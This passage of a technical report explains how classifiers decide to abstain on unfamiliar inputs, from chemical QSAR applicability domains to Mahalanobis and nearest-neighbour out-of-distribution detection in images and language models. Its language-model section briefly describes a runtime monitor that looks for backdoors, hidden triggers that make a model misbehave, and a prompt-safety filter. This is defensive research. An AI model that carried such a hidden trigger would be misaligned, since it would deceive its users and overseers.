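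The 2017 comparison is also limited as evidence about outliers, because for most of the data sets Klingspohn and colleagues chose the test molecules at random from the same collection as the training molecules. In this report's terms, nearly all of them were ordinary inputs, some of them isolated. The experiment is good evidence that distance poorly predicts a classifier's mistakes on ordinary molecules, but much weaker evidence about molecules from chemical families missing from the collection, which are the ones that worry regulators. Klingspohn and colleagues themselves say that reducing errors may be the wrong test of a novelty measure, and that a chemist can still use such a measure to recognize that a molecule is new.

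More recent work gives a practical reason to keep using distance. *PROFIS*, a 2025 paper, describes a program that searches for new molecules likely to act on a chosen protein by looking for those that a classifier labels with the greatest possible confidence. The paper therefore defines the domain by similarity to the three nearest training molecules instead of by confidence. Such a search will tend to find any molecules for which the classifier is confident and wrong, and a confidence threshold would accept all of them. Distance adds information that the search has not already used to select molecules.

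Developers can check whether their own model performs worse on molecules farther from its training data. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures*, a 2025 review, describes dividing test molecules into groups by distance from the training set and measuring performance in each. If performance does not fall with distance, a distance threshold will not improve accuracy. If it falls sharply in one group, the developer learns which molecules the laboratory should test next.

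### What a regulator does with a molecule outside the domain

Under the OECD's framework, an assessor should normally set aside a prediction for a molecule clearly outside the domain. The developer or user can argue for an exception, for example if a laboratory test is technically impossible and the regulator still needs a value. If a molecule is near the edge of the domain, or its position is unclear, the assessor goes on to check the prediction's reliability separately. So the threshold is less final for a regulator than for an automatic classifier, because an expert can consider other evidence before deciding.

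That evidence may come from tests on similar molecules. A molecule may be outside the domain only because nobody had tested anything like it when the developer built the model. If laboratories have since tested similar molecules and the model predicts those results well, the OECD accepts that its prediction for the original molecule has become more reliable, even though that molecule is still formally outside the domain.

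If only one of two predictions is inside the domain, the regulator may rely on that one. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives this as an example of a justification it would expect to see in a company's report.

An international guideline, ICH M7, lets a drug company use two QSARs of different types to judge whether an impurity in a medicine causes mutations. One applies rules written by experts, and the other uses statistical patterns learned from test results. If both predict that the impurity does not cause mutations, the company can treat it as non-mutagenic without a laboratory test. But one of the models may return no prediction because the impurity is outside its domain. According to the Committee on Mutagenicity, a company that treats every such impurity as mutagenic may face unnecessary costs and delays.

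The committee recommends a thorough expert review instead. The expert looks for tested molecules with a similar structure, checks the impurity for groups of atoms that could react with DNA and considers what the body might turn it into. Drug companies have also run another model, tested the impurity in the laboratory, controlled its concentration or taken no further action. The committee cites a 2021 study in which experts reached a conclusion for 75% of out-of-domain results, where the model had withheld one. This figure does not show how often laboratory tests would have confirmed the experts' conclusions.

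ICH M7 also gives a reason to expect most of these impurities to be harmless. Chemists understand well which structures react with DNA, so a molecule that could cause mutations is unlikely to fall outside the models' coverage. This argument relies on knowledge of chemistry rather than on the distance score, and it is only as strong as that knowledge. It is fairly strong for the Ames test but would be much weaker for other kinds of genetic damage, for which the committee cites a 2020 review that found the available models unreliable.

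A developer can also enlarge the domain by adding training data. The software company Instem says in *Leadscope Model Applier™ v2026* that it did this for its model of bacterial mutations. Drug companies often keep their structures secret, so Instem added publicly available molecules that resemble them. A secret molecule can then fall inside the domain without being in the training set, but whether the model predicts it correctly still depends on how closely its toxicity matches that of the similar public molecules.

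## Image classifiers that measure distance to class centroids

Many developers of image classifiers decide when to abstain by measuring an input's distance in feature space, often the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centroid. The simplest way to abstain is to withhold every prediction with low confidence, since the neural network already outputs a confidence for each label. Developers turn to distance because confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data, which makes it a poor way to catch outliers.

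### Confidence far from the data

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, and the confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Suppose that there are two classes and that an input x gets the logits x and −x. For positive x the confidence is

eˣ / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ)

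The predicted probability is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all the training points lie between −2 and 2, no example supports the higher figure, which comes from extending a straight line beyond the data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in a large family of networks. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, and each applies in a convex region of the input space. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, so a line running outwards from the origin must eventually stay in one region for good. In that region, the logit of class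 k for the input αx is

α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. As α grows, the class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vₖ in a region, and a trained network is very unlikely to violate this condition. The result holds for almost every direction x, except those in which two classes tie. The theorem also requires an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. It doesn't cover transformer networks because they are not piecewise linear.

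Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much of the effect remains in real images. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, and the network still assigned more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images.

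Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, doesn't solve the problem. With a divisor of 10, the two-class example reaches 0.99995 at x = 50 instead of x = 5. By contrast, the logits of networks built from Gaussian kernels all shrink to zero far from the training points, so each of K labels gets a probability close to 1/K.

Training can directly reduce a network's confidence on outliers. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, altered each one to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on photographs of house numbers, which are far outliers, fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The penalty did not help with near outliers from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, where average confidence stayed at 0.76.

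### Distance to the nearest class centroid

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the method that most later work in this section builds on. The method requires a trained classifier and its training data, and it does not change the classifier.

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features f(x), usually the numbers just before the logits.
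2. Average the features of each class c to get its centroid μ꜀.
3. Subtract from each training image's features the centroid of its class, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of what remains, over all classes together.
4. For a new image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every centroid and keep the smallest:

score(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ꜀)′ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀)

5. Optionally, do the same at several layers of the network and add up the scores with a weight for each layer.
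6. Abstain if the result exceeds a threshold, for example the one that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

Suppose the network has two features that vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. One input differs from the nearest centroid by 2 in the first feature only, and another differs by 2 in the second feature only. Both have a Euclidean distance of 2, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of a class's images have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 5.99 from its centroid, so a classifier with that threshold accepts the first input and rejects the second.

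All classes share one covariance matrix because there is rarely enough data to estimate a separate one for each class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and in one experiment by Lee and colleagues the network had 512 features. The covariance matrix of 500 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse. Leverage has the same problem when there are more descriptors than molecules.

Lee and colleagues justify the method by a link between bell curves and softmax. If the features of each class follow a bell curve around its centroid and all the curves have the same covariance, the log-probability of class c is, up to a constant,

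−½ f′Σ⁻¹f + f′Σ⁻¹μ꜀ − ½ μ꜀′Σ⁻¹μ꜀

where f stands for f(x). The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. The remaining terms are linear in f, exactly like the logits of a softmax classifier. The cancelled term grows with the square of the distance from the origin, and without it the probabilities no longer reveal whether an input is far from every class. The Mahalanobis score keeps it. The reading of 20 that Chow's rule assigned to class B, for example, is 11 standard deviations from B's centroid, so its squared distance is 121.

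Although bell-shaped features imply a softmax classifier, a network with a softmax layer need not have bell-shaped features. To support the assumption that it does, Lee and colleagues report that assigning each test image to its nearest centroid was about as accurate as using the network's own labels. This result shows that the centroids are in sensible places, but it gives little information about the shape of the data far from them, where the threshold lies.

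### The first results and their tuning

Lee and colleagues trained two types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers). Their outliers were images from the other collections, from TinyImageNet (small photographs of many kinds of object) and from LSUN (photographs of scenes). Before scoring a new image, they also altered it slightly to bring it closer to the nearest centroid, which tends to separate the scores of ordinary images and outliers.

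The table shows what each addition contributed for one ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers. ODIN is the 2018 method by Liang, Li and Srikant that alters the input and rescales the logits.

| Outlier score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 68% | 0.90 |
| ODIN | 13% | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 45% | 0.94 |
| With altered input | 8% | 0.98 |
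| With several layers | 9% | 0.98 |
| With both | 4% | 0.99 |

The plain distance detected outliers better than confidence did, but not as well as ODIN. Most of the final improvement came from the two additions, which require tuning the size of the alteration and the weight of each layer. For these results, Lee and colleagues tuned those settings on a separate set of 1,000 images for each pairing of ordinary images and outliers. Each set included the same kind of outlier that the method was later tested on, and developers usually don't have such examples.

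Lee and colleagues also tuned the method on ordinary images and adversarial versions of them, with no real outliers. The FPR95 on house numbers rose from 4% to 24% for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and from 8% to 58% for the one trained on CIFAR-100. Networks trained on house numbers lost much less, and the method still beat ODIN tuned in the same way. But their claim that the method keeps its performance without outlier examples does not hold for CIFAR-100.

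*Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) cites two earlier studies which found that tuning a detector on a set of outliers biases it towards that set. For this reason, its experiments leave out the weighted combination of layers. Later researchers have mostly used only the last layer of features, which needs no outlier examples.

Centroids also make it easy to add a class. With enough labelled images of the new class, a developer can average their features and update the shared covariance without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues started with half the classes of CIFAR-100 and added the rest one at a time. They measured the area under a curve plotting accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones. Their method reached 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for retraining only the softmax layer.

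### Why near outliers get low scores

The photographs in CIFAR-10 look like those in CIFAR-100, unlike images of house numbers, although CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as automobile and bird, are different. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found that Mahalanobis distance in a network trained on CIFAR-100 separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of only 0.75.

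To find out why, they split the squared distance into a sum over independent directions in feature space:

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

Here l is the input's displacement from the centroid in one direction, and λ is the variance in that direction. The outliers were further from the centroid than ordinary images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but at similar distances in all the others. These other directions still contributed a large part of the total, and their random variation hid the difference.

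Suppose, for example, that an outlier is 4 standard deviations from the nearest centroid in one direction and typical of ordinary images in 1,000 others. The first direction adds 16 to the squared distance. The others add about 1,000, with a standard deviation of √2000 ≈ 45 across images. The extra 16 is small compared with this variation, so the AUROC is only about 0.6.

Ren and colleagues' remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more bell curve to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance to its centroid:

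relative score = D²(nearest class) − D²(all data)

In a direction where all the classes have the same average, the variance within classes equals the overall variance, so the class distance and the overall distance are the same and cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within classes. For example, if two equally common classes have centroids at −10 and 10 and each has a variance of 1, the overall variance is 101. An outlier at 6 adds 16 to the class distance and 36/101 ≈ 0.4 to the overall distance, so nearly all of the 16 remains after subtraction.

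The relative distance has no settings to tune. The table gives the AUROC for some of the tests by Ren and colleagues. A pretrained network has already been trained on a large, general dataset, and fine-tuning trains it further on the task's own data. BERT is a language model.

| Ordinary inputs and outliers | Network | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.75 | 0.81 |
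| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Known and unknown genetic sequences | Trained from scratch | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Requests inside and outside an assistant's range | BERT, pretrained only | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Requests inside and outside an assistant's range | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.98 |

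The gain disappears in the fine-tuned vision transformer and in BERT fine-tuned on requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not help separate the classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to remove. BERT fine-tuned on genetic sequences was an exception, with an AUROC of 0.56 for the plain distance and 0.72 for the relative distance.

The genetic data also show that a classifier can get worse at detecting outliers as it becomes more accurate. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, the accuracy of the network trained from scratch rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks may therefore get a poor outlier score from the plain distance. The relative distance improved along with accuracy.

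The relative distance can miss an input that is extremely unusual in a direction all the classes share, such as overall brightness, because the subtraction cancels that difference too. Later tests on ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), fit this explanation. The relative distance reduced the FPR95 from 66.8% to 55.8% on NINCO, a set of outliers from which researchers had removed all ImageNet classes, but raised the average FPR95 on four other outlier sets from about 41% to 56%.

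### Pretraining

Using a better network can improve detection more than refining the distance formula. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. The transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories. It separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.96 using the plain Mahalanobis distance, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier result. The researchers also reached 0.96 when they tried the task themselves, though they do not present this as the limit of human performance.

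Pretraining also improved outlier detection based on confidence. In the same network, the largest softmax probability gave an AUROC of 0.92, already well above the earlier record, so pretraining accounts for more of the improvement than the choice of score does.

Pretraining helps some networks more than others. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a network with an older design that had been pretrained on the same data, and its AUROC was only 0.82. They also compared a transformer pretrained without labels to one pretrained with labels, stopping the latter early so that both were about equally accurate on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 0.89 without labels and 0.93 with them.

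In tests by Ren and colleagues, fine-tuning a vision transformer also raised the plain distance's score from 0.67 to 0.94. A general network has many features that are irrelevant to the task, and they add variation to the distance.

The CIFAR-10 images were outliers only relative to the fine-tuning data. ImageNet-21k has categories for cars, trucks and birds, so the network had already learned from labelled photographs of them. The result shows that a network can separate near outliers well if it learned about similar objects earlier, but it is weaker evidence about objects that appear in neither dataset.

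A few examples of the outliers improve the result further. Fort and colleagues trained a small additional classifier on the transformer's features and reached an AUROC of 0.987 with one image from each CIFAR-10 class, and 0.995 with ten. These figures, like the tuned results of Lee and colleagues, apply to outliers of a known kind.

### The length of the features

Mahalanobis distance detects outliers much better in some networks than in others, even when the networks classify equally well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two pretrained ImageNet classifiers at the usual 95% threshold. SwinV2-B, with 87.1% accuracy, accepted 58.2% of the NINCO outliers, while a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy accepted only 31.3%.

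They traced the difference to the method's two assumptions, that the features of each class follow a bell curve and that all classes have the same covariance. In SwinV2-B, extreme feature values were far more common than in a bell curve. The feature vectors also varied greatly in length (distance from the origin), both within and between classes. In the second network, the lengths were roughly those expected from the bell curves.

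When classes have unequal spreads, a distance based on their shared variance can rank an ordinary input as farther away than an outlier. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 9 and 1 along some direction, so the shared variance is 5. An ordinary member of the first class lies 6 from its centroid, or two standard deviations for that class. Its squared distance divided by the shared variance is 36/5 = 7.2. An outlier lies 4 from the centroid of the second class, or four standard deviations for that class, but the same calculation gives only 16/5 = 3.2. Any threshold that rejects this outlier also rejects the ordinary input.

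Müller and Hein found that inputs with short feature vectors got low outlier scores in such networks, whether or not they resembled the training data. This explains why the classifier accepts some very simple images. A plain black image, for example, activates few of the network's units, so its feature vector is short.

To fix this, they divide each feature vector by its length before computing anything else. For example, (3,4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6,0.8). The centroids, the covariance and the new input's score then depend only on the directions of the vectors. In SwinV2-B, this halved a measure of how much the class variances differ from the shared variance, and the FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

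Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of outliers.

| Test | Plain distance | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average FPR95, five outlier sets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Average FPR95, NINCO only | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| Noise tests failed by SwinV2, of 17 | 10 | 0 |

A network failed a noise test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. Normalisation improved the five-set average for 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths had no problem for normalisation to correct.

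Near outliers remain difficult to detect. After normalisation, SwinV2-B accepted 1.6% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, but 62.0% of those from SSB-hard, whose categories closely resemble ImageNet's. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best classifier still accepted an average of 17.7% of outliers across the five sets.

Other recent work changes different parts of the formula. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found that the plain distance struggles with near outliers, and it adjusts the covariance matrix instead of the features. *MahaVar* (2026) starts from normalised features and uses the variance of the distances to all the centroids. For example, two inputs may both have a smallest distance of 10, while the other distances are about 50 for one and about 12 for the other. The variance is higher for the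 first input, which is clearly closest to one class, than for the second, which is almost equally close to several.

### Centroid distances in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a feature vector for each token at every layer. To apply Mahalanobis distance, a developer has to decide how to combine these vectors and which texts to measure the distance from.

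The simplest way to combine them is to average them, as *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does in a filter that classifies prompts to a language model as safe or unsafe. It computes a centroid for each class and a shared covariance from the filter's training prompts, then flags any new prompt that is too far from both centroids. This is Lee and colleagues' method with two classes. A flagged prompt is unfamiliar but not necessarily unsafe.

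Averaging a text's token features can hide an outlier. If the tokens of ordinary texts all have a feature value near 0, and those of a strange text alternate between −5 and 5, both averages are close to 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates this with artificial data and replaces the average with a learned weighting of the tokens. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which concerns models that control robots from camera images and instructions, computes a separate distance at each token position and keeps the largest.

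When a classifier uses the largest token distance, a single unusual token is enough to flag an input, but ordinary inputs are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each of 20 independent tokens in an ordinary input had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, 64% of ordinary inputs would be flagged. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using the largest distance in each input rather than the distances of single tokens.

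The number of features is another difficulty. A layer with 4,096 features has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, far more than a small reference set can determine. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only each feature's variance and ignores how the features vary together. Its method applies this simplified distance to the change in the last token's features from one layer to the next, combines the results from all layers and abstains when the combined result exceeds a threshold set on calibration data.

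A simplified distance that ignores correlations between features can miss unusual combinations. Suppose that two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An input with the values 1 and −1 is typical in each feature but very unusual as a pair. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 200 with the correlation included and 2 without it.

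The choice of layer also affects detection. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* looks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It reports that the signal appears in the middle layers of one model family and in the late layers of another, so it monitors every layer. Lee and colleagues had also found that earlier layers sometimes detected outliers better than the last, but they used examples of outliers to weight the layers.

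### What "far" means when the training data is much of the web

These language-model methods measure distance from a specific set of examples, not from everything the model learned from. *AdaptiveGuard* uses a filter's training prompts, and *VLA-FAIL* uses a robot model's fine-tuning data. *LPDS* (2026) tests how well language models cope with variations of the same problem. It measures how far a response's features lie from those of variations that the model answered correctly. A large distance means that the response is unlike the model's successful ones, even if similar text is common on the web.

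A smaller reference set is more practical, partly because developers often cannot obtain a model's pretraining data. Even if they could, a single centroid would be of little use, because web data, like the eight-point example, forms separate groups. Nearest-neighbour distance would work with separate groups, but most inputs would be close to something in the data.

A developer can also define outliers by a list of labels. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, can classify an image by comparing it with the names of possible classes. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the class names from CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 and treated images that matched a CIFAR-10 name as outliers. They achieved an AUROC of 0.95 without giving CLIP any example images from either dataset for this task. The method requires the developer to know what the outliers will be called.

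When a developer fine-tunes a web-trained model for a narrow task, an input's distance to the class centroids depends on both the web data and the fine-tuning data. Suppose the dog classifier starts from such a model and is fine-tuned only on summer photographs. None of them shows a husky in snow, but the model may have learned from many similar images on the web and place such a photograph near the husky centroid. The classifier would then accept it and probably label it correctly. Cats are just as common on the web, but a model that separates cats from dogs will place a cat far from all four centroids. Distance is therefore a much better guide to whether an input fits the listed classes than to whether the model has learned from anything like it.

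Inputs that are rare even on the web remain a risk despite web-scale training, because the model may have no useful features for them and could place them near a centroid by accident. Müller and Hein found that, before normalisation, a CLIP-based classifier failed 14 of the 17 noise tests, more than the SwinV2 model did.

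## Image classifiers that measure distance to the nearest training images

The Mahalanobis distance to a class centroid works well only if the class's features roughly follow a bell curve. A classifier can avoid this assumption by storing the training images and measuring a new input's distance to the closest ones. Engineers used such nearest-distance rules on tables of measurements for years before anyone made them work well on photographs.

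### The rule on raw measurements

Angiulli (2007), in *Condensed Nearest Neighbor Data Domain Description*, studied a rule that finds the distances δ₁, …, δₖ from an input to its k nearest training points and accepts the input if

(δ₁ʳ + … + δₖʳ)^(1/r) ≤ θ

The developer chooses k, r and the limit θ. With r = 1, the left-hand side is the sum of the distances, and for very large r it is close to the largest distance, δₖ. If k = 1, the rule accepts every input within θ of any training point. If k = 2 and r = 1, the accepted region is made up of ellipses, because an ellipse contains the points whose distances to two fixed points add up to at most a given total.

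The program has to store and search the training points, so Angiulli looked for a smaller subset that gives the same accept-or-reject decisions on the training points as the full set. Finding the smallest such subset is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly for large data sets, but his algorithm finds a fairly small one in two passes through the data. In tests on data with 2 to 36 measurements per item, it usually kept between a few percent and 20% of the points.

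In one test, the ordinary inputs were small patches from outdoor photographs, each showing a path. Cutting the training set to less than 10% of its points raised the share of outliers rejected from 90.7% to 98.4%, and raised the false-alarm rate only from 1.2% to 1.5%. Removing training points can only lengthen an input's distances to its nearest neighbours, so with the same θ the rule rejects every outlier and ordinary input that it rejects with the full set, and usually more.

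Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, describes a similar score, the average distance to the k nearest training points. He points out that if k includes all n training points and the distances are squared, the score is a centroid distance plus a constant:

(1/n) Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − x̄‖² + (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the centroid, and the last term is the same for every input. In the eight-point example that term is 18, so the input (5,1) in the gap scores 18 and the input (11,1) just outside the right-hand square scores 36 + 18 = 54. With k = 1 the order reverses, because (5,1) is 3.16 from its nearest neighbour and (11,1) is only 1.41 from its own. A larger k therefore makes the score more like a distance to the centroid.

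Dalitz measures the distance from each training point to the others and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of these distances exceeds it. He tried this on scans of two nineteenth-century books of Byzantine chant, with 5,462 training symbols and 11,549 test symbols. The rule detected broken, merged and unknown symbols well but was much worse at detecting stray marks, many of which look like the dots and commas of the notation. The false-alarm rate was slightly higher than the chosen share, probably because the hand-picked training symbols were cleaner than those on the test pages.

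### Why pixel distances fail

A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. A program could treat these as measurements and apply the same rule, but distances behave differently in so many dimensions.

Suppose that every coordinate of two points is an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1. The squared difference in one coordinate has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The squared distance is the sum of these differences over d coordinates, so it has a mean of d/6 and a standard deviation of √(7d/180). Because the mean grows in proportion to d and the standard deviation only in proportion to √d, the distances vary less relative to their average as d increases.

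| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | Distance to the nearest of 50,000 random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | about 0.002 |
| 3,072 | 22.6 | 0.24 | about 21.7 |

The nearest of 50,000 points is more than 200 times closer than the average point in two dimensions, but only about 4% closer in 3,072 dimensions. In that many dimensions, having a near neighbour is therefore very weak evidence that an input resembles the training data.

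A plain grey image, with every value at 0.5, is about √(3072/12) = 16 from a typical random point. That is closer than the random points are to their own nearest neighbours, so the rule would give the grey image a lower outlier score than the random points. Real photographs are less extreme than random points because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, but a plain image can still get a low outlier score by being closer to photographs than they are to each other.

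Pixel distance also depends more on brightness and position than on content. Adding 0.1 to every value in a photograph moves it by 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5. Replacing an object that covers 8 by 8 pixels with a different one, so that each of the 192 values changes by 0.3, moves it by only 0.3 × √192 = 4.2. The brighter photograph is therefore further from the original than the one with a different object. Position can matter even more. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1 and moves it by 55.4, which is twice its distance from a plain grey image.

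### Nearest neighbours in feature space

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule to a trained network's features instead of pixels. The method has five steps.

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features just before the logits.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length.
3. Compute and normalise the features of the new image in the same way.
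4. Measure the Euclidean distance from the new image's vector to every stored vector, and take the k-th smallest as the outlier score.
5. Abstain if the score exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

Feature space can also have thousands of dimensions (2,048 in the ImageNet experiment below), but its coordinates are far from independent because training places images of the same class close together.

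Normalisation makes the score depend only on the directions of the feature vectors, as in Müller and Hein's later version of the Mahalanobis distance. The squared distance between two normalised vectors is 2 − 2 cos φ, where φ is the angle between them. Ordinary images tend to have longer feature vectors than outliers, which can make the distances between ordinary images large. For example, suppose a training image has the features (10,0), an ordinary image (14,1) and an outlier (8,3). The ordinary image is 4.1 from the training image and the outlier is only 3.6 from it, but normalisation changes these distances to 0.07 and 0.36.

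Normalisation was essential. Without it, the FPR95 in the ImageNet experiment was about 61 percentage points higher, and the classifier accepted nearly all outliers.

### The ImageNet experiment

Sun and colleagues used ImageNet photographs as ordinary images. They took outliers from four other collections: iNaturalist, SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surface patterns), using only categories that do not occur in ImageNet.

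They trained a ResNet-50 network in two ways. Standard training rewards only correct labels. Supervised contrastive training also pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images away. The earlier method SSD+ applies the Mahalanobis distance to a contrastively trained network, so comparing it with nearest neighbours on the same network shows the effect of the distance measure alone. The table gives the FPR95 for each set of outliers.

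| Outlier score | Training | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | Standard | 55.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Standard | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 55.8% | 87.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | Standard | 59.0% | 68.8% | 76.3% | 11.8% | 54.0% |
| SSD+ | Contrastive | 57.2% | 78.2% | 81.2% | 36.4% | 63.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | Contrastive | 30.2% | 49.0% | 59.2% | 15.6% | 38.5% |

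The paper's main result is a "24.77%" reduction in FPR95 compared with SSD+. That figure is in percentage points, from 63.24% to 38.47%, and the relative reduction is 39%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to SSD+'s assumption that classes are bell-shaped, which becomes less realistic with 1,000 varied classes. A statistical test also showed that the features of each class did not follow a bell curve. The advantage over Mahalanobis distance was about as large in a vision transformer, where the average FPR95 was 38% with neighbours and 63% with Mahalanobis distance.

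The advantage over other kinds of score is less clear. The paper reports a lead of 18 points over the best rival, ODIN, but ODIN used the network with standard training and the neighbour method did not. When both methods use that network, the lead shrinks to 2.5 points, and ODIN has a slightly higher AUROC (0.854 against 0.850). With standard training, the neighbour method also beats the network's own confidence on average only because of its results on the Textures set. On the other three sets, the average FPR95 was 68% for the neighbour method and 67% for confidence.

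### The choice of k and the cost

Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose 1,000 for ImageNet, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 50 for CIFAR-10. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 training images per class, so with k = 1,000 an input gets a low score only if it is near about as many training images as a class contains. A few mislabelled or damaged images therefore have almost no effect on the score. Replacing the k-th distance with the average of the first k distances, as in Dalitz's rule, gave similar results.

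Storing 2,048 numbers for each of about 1.2 million training images, at four bytes per number, takes nearly 10 gigabytes. One shared covariance matrix and the centroids of 1,000 classes take up only about 25 megabytes.

Sun and colleagues reduced the memory needed to about 100 megabytes by storing a random 1% of the images. They also reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to keep it the same share of the stored images. The FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, so a random sample was enough for the networks they tested, without a careful selection like Angiulli's.

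The full search took 10.5 milliseconds per image, including about 7 for running the network, and searching only 1% of the images added no measurable time. SSD+, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, took 28.3 milliseconds, although it compares an input with far fewer points. Computing that distance separately for each of 1,000 classes takes about 1,000 × 2,048² = 4.2 billion multiplications, compared with 1.2 million × 2,048 = 2.5 billion for the full nearest-neighbour search. But the Mahalanobis distance is not inherently slower, because when all classes share a covariance matrix, a program can rescale the features once and then use ordinary Euclidean distances, which takes only a few million multiplications.

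### Dependence on how densely the data were sampled

The k-th nearest distance gives an estimate of how common inputs like the new one are. If the ball around an input that just reaches its k-th neighbour has volume V, the density of the training data there is approximately

k / (n × V)

If the nearest training images are close to an input, the estimated density of training data around it is high. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the distance is equivalent to thresholding the estimated probability that the input is ordinary. The proof assumes that outliers are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions of ordinary data. Near outliers violate this assumption if they concentrate around the training classes.

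*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) notes that a large neighbour distance suggests the training data cover a region only sparsely. But sparse coverage may just reflect how somebody collected the data. Suppose the dog classifier has 2,000 training photographs each of Huskies, Labradors and Retrievers but only 100 of Dachshunds. With k = 200, at least half of any Dachshund's 200 nearest neighbours must be dogs of other breeds, so even a typical Dachshund can get a high outlier score. If the calibration set has the same proportions, Dachshunds make up only 1.6% of it, so the classifier could reject every one of them and still have a false-alarm rate of 5%. A centroid score needs only enough Dachshunds to estimate their average, provided their spread is similar to that of the other breeds.

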